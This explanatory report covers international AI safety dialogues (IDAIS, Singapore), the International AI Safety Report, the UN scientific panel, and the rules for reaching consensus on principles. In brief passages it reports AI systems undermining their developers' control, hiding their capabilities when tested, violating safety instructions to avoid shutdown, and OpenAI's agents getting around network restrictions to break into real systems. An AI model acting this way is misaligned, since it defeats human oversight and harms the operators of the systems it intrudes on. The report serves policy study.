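IDAIS is the closest thing AI has to Pugwash. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting, and a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum runs the series. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS. The participants have published a statement after every meeting.

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories added to their requests |
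|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of human control | Compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems | Worldwide standards, with market access for countries whose rules pass an international audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe that could come at any time | An international body for AI safety authorities, and global funds for research on verification |
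| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing and release delays fixed in a legal compact, identity checks for users of the most dangerous models |

Only four of the 19 people who signed the first statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, worked at Chinese institutions. By the Shanghai meeting, 15 of 32 signatories worked in China. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

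Some participants also came from outside academic science. In Beijing the signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In Venice they included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, a Singaporean official, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

The Venice statement proposed the most ambitious institutions. It called for an international body to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions: registering models, disclosing information about them and setting tripwires to give early warning of danger. The body could later set standards for verifying that states were enforcing their own rules. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm, and states could require independent experts to approve it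 before training continued.

The signatories in Shanghai described the danger as already visible, whereas they had previously placed it mostly in the future. They wrote that some AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society, was narrower. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which loss of control appears only as a warning near the end. The earlier requests for a third of research budgets and for an international body are absent. Instead, the signatories asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and to share information about threats. They also wanted governments to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check whether a customer is ordering part of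 a dangerous pathogen.

A likely reason for the change is that terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so neither has to accuse the other. Edelman also identifies attacks by non-state actors as a concern that Washington and Beijing share. The London group was no less insistent on law, however, and wanted thresholds for testing and delayed release "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

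The participants have used non-binding statements to ask for compulsory rules since their first meeting, whereas the biologists in 1975 wrote rules for themselves.

### Did governments listen?

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counts the Oxford and Beijing statements among unofficial texts that informed later official negotiations. That is plausible but hard to check, and the best-known possible examples of such influence are weak.

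In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 27 governments and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul to work out shared thresholds for unacceptable AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The timing is consistent with the Beijing meeting having influenced the agreement, but governments had been discussing frontier risks since a British summit the previous November. China did not join the agreement, even though its officials had heard the scientists' case in person.

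Companies made their own safety commitments in Seoul, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines two months earlier. ByteDance's head of research had signed them too, but ByteDance did not sign in Seoul, so attending the dialogue was clearly not enough to get a company to sign.

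There is a better case for influence on the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, because the people, terms and dates match. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed red lines and "yellow" warning lines for AI in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, which also recommended early-warning thresholds. A year after Zhou's proposal, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, which set red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 large models against them. It might have done this anyway, since Western companies were publishing similar frameworks.

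Some of the Chinese participants also gained a position from which to advise their government. Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, all signed IDAIS statements and then helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. In July, an official confirmed that the association had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a significant victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophic risks, but thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. In Haas's Mediterranean case, such access came before any change in policy, and China may still be at the stage where advisers have access but policy has not yet changed.

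MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. Nobody has shown that he got the idea from the dialogues.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

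Two years passed before Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold further official talks (South China Morning Post, 2026). Private experts can suggest an agenda, but they can't make two bureaucracies prepare for the same meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about them, and that China has a similar problem.

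### Why Singapore, and for how long?

Singapore's government has twice brought American and Chinese AI researchers together, in April 2025 and May 2026. The first meeting led to a statement on research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, by Li's count. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the steering committee for the second, which included all four founders of IDAIS. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory sat on the committee alongside Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI companies. All the contributors took part in their individual capacities.

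Singapore has close defence ties with the United States, and China is its largest trading partner, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with both. It does not compete with either to build the most capable models, and it has its own AI safety institute, whose staff can follow the technical discussion. The choice of subject also helped, because researchers can agree on which safety problems need work without endorsing any country's laws or export controls.

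That position became harder to hold in the summer of 2026. In June the United States held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which now has 24 signatories. Singapore has been one of them since December 2025, so it is only relatively neutral. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report on a discussion later that month in which experts described the Chinese organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. Several also worried that the two groups would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

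This makes the choice of venue for a scientific meeting more of a political statement. The 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended the day before China's annual World AI Conference opened, which made it convenient for the scientists to meet senior officials. Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation at that conference. An American scientist who accepted a similar invitation now might appear to be endorsing that organisation, and could face questions at home. A Chinese scientist would have the same difficulty at an event connected with Pax Silica. Organisers will probably rely more on places like Singapore and London, and have less access to Chinese officials as a result.

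The contacts have continued so far. Chinese officials and American participants, including the Asia Society, met in Beijing in late August 2026 for a "Track 1.5" dialogue, in which officials and private experts take part together, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). But participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues.

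### Who chose the scientists?

Even a meeting with a perfect balance of Americans and Chinese would leave out nearly everyone whom AI affects. Hurlbut criticized Asilomar partly for this. If the people who develop a technology decide which of its risks deserve attention, the public can only react to their agenda. Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to AI, and in particular to a 2017 conference at Asilomar where researchers and other invited experts, many of whom stood to benefit from AI, endorsed a set of principles for the field.

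The charge of self-interest only partly fits IDAIS. Some scientists at Asilomar hoped to avoid legislation, whereas the IDAIS signatories have repeatedly asked for it, including audits and registration that would burden their own colleagues. But people who work on AI safety asked three times for their field to receive a sum equal to a third of AI research spending. They may be right that the field needs the money, but they would also be its main recipients.

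The criticism of the agenda is harder to answer. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found common ground on fairly ordinary matters, such as making systems reliable and algorithms transparent. The IDAIS participants chose to concentrate on catastrophes instead, which may be the right priority, but they are a small group.

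Experts are needed to explain whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but lay people can decide how much of that risk to accept. Lay reviewers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made that kind of decision about recombinant DNA, although defenders of expert meetings argue that the subject is too technical for anyone else. The experts at a meeting can also cover too narrow a range of fields, as at Asilomar, which was short of infection experts.

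Speed is a better argument against public consultation, which could never match the two to four days IDAIS participants need to agree on a statement. However, drafting has not caused the delay. The signatories first asked for compulsory registration and independent audits in October 2023, and in October 2026 scientists were still writing open letters because the leading companies had made only voluntary commitments. A few months of public consultation in 2023 would have added little to that delay and might have given the requests more political weight.

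Organisers can also invite more people, as IDAIS has done, but it has mostly added former politicians, policy scholars and company executives. None of the signatories at the first four meetings was listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or India. Wider invitations would probably change the agenda too. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A scientists' meeting that gave every government an equal say might therefore spend less time on safety.

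A 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts suggests that experts and the public differ less on regulation than on AI in general. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

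A 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues also compared 582 AI researchers with 838 members of the American public. The questions were about AI systems capable of subjective experience, so the answers are poor evidence about rules for today's models. Majorities of both groups wanted developers to adopt safeguards now against the risks of such systems, and both groups were divided over whether anyone should create them.

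American experts may therefore represent the American public reasonably well on whether to regulate AI, but much less well on whether the technology is worth having. The organisers' choice of experts also matters. In the Pew survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

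## Agreeing on the evidence first

Organisers who bring together scientists from rival countries often ask them to agree on the facts before they discuss rules. Governments that reject each other's policies may still accept the same description of what AI models can do. The rules also depend on the facts, because a norm that laboratories should test for a danger is useful only if scientists agree on which tests detect it. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told a new UN panel in March 2026 that its work would help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions.

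Experience in other fields partly supports agreeing on the evidence first. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that a shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee cooperation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. Agreeing on the facts gave governments a reason to negotiate but did not settle who would bear the cost of cutting emissions, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

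### Two assessments compared

A scientific assessment is a report that sums up what researchers know and dispute, usually without recommending policy. AI has two major international ones. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs it, names the IPCC as its inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created and which issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio co-chairs that panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

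| Step | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sum up the evidence on general-purpose AI, especially risks from the most capable models | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI every year |
| Authors | A chair and a team of more than 30 writers | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Drafting | Writers and chapter leads draft, under two lead writers | Members draft, with help from UN staff |
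| Review | Outside specialists, then government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society | Wider consultation with outside experts planned after the preliminary report |
| Dissent | Writers decide which objections to act on | Members affirm "broad" agreement and need not endorse every point |
| Approval | The chair takes final responsibility | The panel itself decides, without UN approval |

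Most of the experts behind the Safety Report only advised. The advisory panel that governments and international bodies named could give only technical feedback. Eighteen industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also commented on the draft. Reviewing the draft lets companies correct mistakes about their own models and see criticism before the public does. Pouget and colleagues point out that the British government set up the original procedures by itself and gave the chair full editorial control. Britain's AI Security Institute still shares the secretariat role with Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

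The UN panel's open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. UN bodies assessed the candidates and the Secretary-General proposed 40, and no country could have more than two. Some members come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, in regions that IDAIS has largely left out. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, have only four members between them.

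Governments gave the panel a mandate but no rules of procedure. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence the panel.

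The members therefore had to decide how to work while they were already writing. They had to present their findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. The Dialogue is a UN forum where governments meet companies, academics and civil society, and it cannot make or enforce rules. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the members worked for three months before the Dialogue opened, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online.

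Like Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany have worked on both assessments, as senior advisers on the Safety Report and as members of the UN panel. Because of this overlap, when the two groups agree, as they do about how far testing lags behind AI's capabilities, their agreement should not count as two separate confirmations.

### How states voted

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but had no consensus when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The appointments passed with 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than 70 of the 193 member states did not vote.

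AP (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She complained that the selection had not been transparent, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov.

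The panel cannot set or enforce rules, so states cede no authority to it. The American worry makes more sense if it is about what the panel might lead to, because Guterres has openly said he wants shared facts to lead to shared rules.

The United States has also stepped back from the Safety Report. It named an adviser for the first edition but is not on the list Bengio and colleagues give for the second. American scientists still take part as individuals. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer sit on the UN panel, and researchers at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon helped write the Safety Report. The government's withdrawal has probably done little harm to the content, but the government with the most power over frontier AI companies can now disown both documents.

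A later vote was much closer. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed the draft, which concerns support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). European countries had backed the panel in February, so in November they probably objected more to the draft's wording or its sponsor than to the scientists.

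### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to choose good rules, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. Both groups of authors call this the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues add that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work. The problem is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the AI assessments put more weight on how slowly proof arrives.

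Much of the delay comes from the way companies and researchers test models. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Many models now score almost perfectly on standard tests, so these tests no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do.

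Assessments of AI can go out of date quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continued, the length would grow by a factor of between $2^{12/7} \approx 3.3$ and $2^{12/4} = 8$ in the year between two annual reports. Over the seven years an IPCC assessment can take, it would grow by a factor of $2^{84/7} = 4{,}096$ even at the slower rate. This is a rough calculation, not a forecast, but it explains why neither AI body adopted the IPCC's timetable.

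Whether governments facing this dilemma should act or wait depends on how likely the danger is and how the cost of the precaution compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units if a suspected danger is real, and that a government that waits for proof will act too late. Acting now is then cheaper on average if the probability of the danger exceeds $1/50$, or 2 per cent. If the precaution cost 25 units, the probability would have to exceed 50 per cent.

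So governments can act reasonably without proof, but they need at least a rough idea of the probabilities. Assessors could supply these without recommending any policy. Bengio and colleagues moved in this direction in 2026 by drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more reserved in its first thematic brief, a short report it can issue between annual editions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

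### Why neither body recommends policy

The General Assembly asked the UN panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations either. The usual reasons, according to Pouget and colleagues, are that neutrality protects the scientists' credibility and keeps them out of international politics. Two governments can accept the same finding about cyberattacks and regulate in opposite ways. Scientists also have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept. And 40 people from 37 countries would have found it far harder to agree on rules in three months than on a description of the evidence.

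The drawback is that someone else has to draw policy conclusions from the findings, and governments can choose whom to listen to. When the preliminary report was launched, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to the UN transcript. A government that prefers to wait can quote the report's passages on uncertainty instead. In their September brief, the panel's members went about as far as their mandate allows by describing safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

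Scientists who want to recommend policy do so outside the Safety Report. The four founders of IDAIS have repeatedly asked for binding rules, and all four worked on the report, Bengio as chair and Russell, Yao and Zhang as senior advisers. Other contributors helped build a research agenda alongside it, the Singapore Consensus of Casper and Mindermann. Because these activities are separate, a government can accept the evidence and reject the demands. But it may still wonder whether people publicly committed to one conclusion weighed the evidence evenly.

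It is also hard to keep advice out of an assessment altogether. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions. In his view, the panel's members assume that AI should spread quickly around the world, although this could make poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies.

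At least one passage in the preliminary report supports his general point. The report calls regular talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes a UN platform as a promising option for hosting them. This comes very close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which provides the panel's secretariat.

### Can outsiders check the panel's independence?

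A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had not shown it was independent. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the group was unlikely to oppose the idea itself. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they complain that the public has to take its independence on trust.

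Money and personal interests are the simplest part of the objection. The panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support, but does not state the amounts or conditions. The report also contains no declarations of the members' interests. Those interests could matter, since Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

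Tucker and colleagues also think the panel played down its disagreements. The members describe their task as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but they present a broad consensus without explaining how they reached it. Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the published findings harder to dismiss, but it would also exclude a serious warning that only a third of the members believed, which a government preparing for unlikely disasters would want to hear.

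The last part of the objection concerns evidence. The panel warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it relies on benchmark scores and the doubling time for software tasks, which Tucker and colleagues consider too close to the developers. This criticism is only partly fair. The doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates models independently, although it needs companies' cooperation to study unreleased ones. No assessor can avoid using company data while companies control access to the models. The panel could still tell readers which findings depend on company data and how far those findings can be trusted.

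The UN's general statements answer some of this. According to its FAQ, panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues had also asked whether governments could filter the text. The panel restated with its September brief that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). For that brief, the members used METR's independent investigation as well as the companies' own disclosures. But a private disclosure does not help outsiders judge a conflict of interest, and these statements do not cover the terms of the funding.

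Other scientific bodies vary in how much they reveal. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, whereas the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The EU's AI Act requires every expert on its scientific panel to make a public declaration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The UN panel could do the same with little effort. Some other proposals from Umeå would take more work, such as publishing records of the panel's deliberations, pooling donations so that no donor pays for a particular report, and separating the scientists more clearly from the UN office that coordinates their secretariat.

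### Approval line by line

The IPCC involves governments much more closely. Scientists write the full report, but representatives of 195 governments must approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying science. A government that has approved every sentence finds it awkward to reject the findings later, and its officials learn the material by arguing over it.

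This takes time and can weaken the text. The whole process usually lasts five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues mention critics who think the search for compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. In 2014, governments removed from one summary charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, although the material stayed in the underlying report.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to copy this model for a broad report every few years, and a separate body of independent scientists to assess advanced AI annually. They warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the material on risks and still fail to win governments' commitment. The UN set up a panel close to the kind they had warned against. The panel did not play down the risks, but it has not won the United States' support.

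Line-by-line approval probably would not have helped. The IPCC works by consensus, so a similar rule would have let the United States, or any other determined government, hold up the text. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) sought to balance rigour and legitimacy in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Their *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that would aim for consensus on the final report, but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary and would note dissenting opinions. No single objector could then block a finding, and readers would still learn who disagreed.

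### Signs that an assessment has failed

An assessment of AI that records no dissent should make readers suspicious, because leading researchers publicly disagree about how dangerous the technology is. When Bengio's team published an interim version of the first Safety Report in 2024, the Irish member of the advisory panel added a short dissent calling its tone "excessively negative" (quoted in Pouget and colleagues). Readers could take that objection into account, but they can't do this with the UN panel's disclaimer that members need not endorse every point, because it doesn't identify which points are in dispute.

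An assessment can also be out of date on the day it appears. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the UN panel described how AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. By then OpenAI's agents had begun to get around network restrictions and break into real systems, which they did from May to July. The company had not yet disclosed the incident, so the panel could not assess it in the report and covered it in its September brief. Such briefs are a sensible remedy, although Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

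Even a sound assessment has no effect if governments do not use it. Use is hard to measure, and attention is weak evidence of it. At a summit in India in February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the Safety Report on stage, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Their discussion shows that officials knew of the report, but not that it changed a decision.

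dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on the day the UN panel released its September brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. Diplomats usually negotiate such texts well in advance, so the brief probably did not prompt the declaration, though the preliminary report may have influenced it.

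Better evidence would be a regulator citing a finding when it changed a rule or a budget. Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions were starting to require some risk-management practices, including some that companies had first adopted in voluntary frontier safety frameworks. This does not mean that the Safety Report was the reason.

The assessments may matter most to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Delegates from these countries will have another chance to use the panel's findings in May 2027, when its next annual report goes to the second Global Dialogue in New York, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

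## Drafting shared principles and deciding what counts as agreement

Scientists who accept the same evidence still have to write down what they want people to do about it. Usually a few organisers prepare a draft, the wider group comments on it, and the organisers revise it until they think the group agrees. The result depends heavily on what the organisers count as agreement, because a hundred researchers will almost never all accept a specific statement.

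### Rules of agreement

Under unanimity, everyone must accept the whole text, so one person can get any sentence removed, much as one government can hold up an IPCC summary. Under a high threshold, the organisers keep each proposal that a fixed share of the group supports, such as 90 per cent. A lone objector can no longer block a proposal, but just over a tenth of the group can, which matters if, say, a fifth of the participants work for companies that would bear the cost.

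Standards engineers often treat a text as agreed when no sustained objection remains, rather than taking a vote. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, the chairs of a working group judge whether the group has dealt with each objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. One person who points out a real flaw can stop a text, even though a hundred people repeating a complaint the group has already answered cannot. The rule rewards good arguments, but it needs chairs whom all sides trust, and they may be hard to find for a meeting of American and Chinese scientists.

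Organisers can also drop the common text and let people write separate statements, each signed only by those who agree with it. Or they can keep a common text and weaken what a signature means. People who sign *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* "agree with the spirit" of its principles. One of these would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Someone who likes the declaration but not the prohibition can therefore sign, and readers cannot tell how many signatories did so.

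Whatever the decision rule, people agree more easily on an aim than on the details. In September 2025, an IETF working group on AI preferences held quick polls while drafting a way for publishers to signal whether AI developers may use their content (IETF, 2025). In one poll, 24 people thought the group could reach consensus and meet its goals "in some form", and 3 did not. Respondents split 15 to 16 on whether the group's remit had the right scope.

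### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited AI researchers and other experts to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The institute wanted to find out whether the participants shared a vision for AI. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers went about this.

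The Asilomar organisers began by reading reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiling a long list of opinions on how people should manage it. They combined overlapping opinions into draft principles, surveyed the participants before the meeting, and revised the drafts heavily in response. At the meeting, small groups discussed the drafts, rewrote some and added several new ones, sometimes leaving several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent.

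The 90 per cent threshold applied to each principle separately, so fewer than 90 per cent of participants may have accepted the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90 per cent support and people's objections were unrelated, only about 9 per cent would have accepted all 23 ($0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$). The true share was probably much higher, because people who like one of these principles tend to like the others, but it can't be calculated from the threshold alone.

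The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 5,720 signatures to the full set. That number is evidence of how far the principles spread, but not of how widely the field agrees with them, because those who disagreed did not sign.

Some participants had conflicting reasons for supporting the principle that, given the lack of consensus, people should not make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him that the wording seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville agreed because he wanted people to assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that. The two would probably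 have divided a research budget differently.

Critics soon pointed out gaps in the list. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, noted that the two transparency principles covered only explanations of why an AI system had caused harm and of judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. Blue and Hogan add that the privacy principle protects the data people generate but not the data others collect about them. They also object that the principles call for AI to benefit as many people as possible without indicating how this could happen in an unequal world.

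The 23 Asilomar principles were easy to endorse because they required so little. The California Legislature restated them all in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), which expresses an opinion and places no duties on anyone.

### How a higher threshold removes the details

In a hypothetical poll, 100 scientists vote on five versions of one idea, each adding a detail to the one before.

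| Proposal | In favour | Kept at 60% | Kept at 75% | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should test powerful models for dangerous abilities | 98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They should do so before release | 92 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outside body should run the tests | 79 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers should withhold any model that fails | 67 | Yes | No | No |
| A model fails if it doubles novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks | 41 | No | No | No |

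With a threshold of 60 per cent, the group would ask companies to withhold any model that failed an outside test. At 90 per cent, it would ask only that they test models before release, so a company could choose its own test and release the model whatever the result. If the group required unanimity, it would not ask companies for anything.

Support cannot rise as details are added to a proposal, because anyone who accepts the longer version must also accept everything in the shorter one. But scientists may agree to a very detailed proposal if it places little burden on any of them, and reject a vague one, such as "AI development should slow down", if it threatens many of them. When agreement requires a high level of support, a sizeable minority can block anything it finds too burdensome, and the burdens usually become clear in the details.

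Real texts show a similar pattern. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements that both Americans and Chinese endorsed. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments agreed that "substantial risks may arise" from misuse of frontier AI or loss of control over it. A few weeks earlier, the 19 signatories of the first IDAIS statement had been more specific, calling for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The comparison is loose because the two groups differed in more than size, and governments would have had to fund some of that spending.

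### Twenty-seven entreaties

Biologists and others met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. The organisers began three months of drafting, revision and endorsement instead of ending the summit with a joint statement, as Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains. This produced 27 separate "entreaties", each endorsed by at least 10 per cent of the participants, or about 30 of the roughly 300 people who attended.

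The low threshold let small groups keep their specific proposals. One working group on AI and biology discussed Evo 2, a model that can design genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had put such data back and posted the modified model online. The entreaty on AI suggests, among other things, sorting models into access levels by risk, as biologists do with laboratories, and keeping confidential logs of orders for synthetic biological molecules. A workshop on Indigenous biotechnologies wrote its own text, *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025), so it did not have to share space with other groups' proposals in a common document.

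Some critics saw the outcome as a failure. In *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, Bossu (2025) asked whether the lack of a joint statement was an admission of failure. She called the entreaty on human genetic modification empty because it only asks for an international debate. Biosafety Now complained in *Spineless again* that the participants reached no consensus on AI, synthetic cells or dangerous pathogens.

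The organisers' choice was defensible, because a single statement from a field that really is divided would have to hide the division or leave out most of what matters. But it made the result harder to use. In 1975, NIH could turn one statement, backed by an overwhelming majority, into conditions for its grants. A funder today would have to choose among 27 texts, some of which could in principle contradict each other. Anyone who disliked the text it chose could object that as many as nine in ten participants had not endorsed it.

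### The Singapore Consensus

The scientists who met in Singapore produced a detailed common text on which AI safety problems most need research, and left out AI policy.

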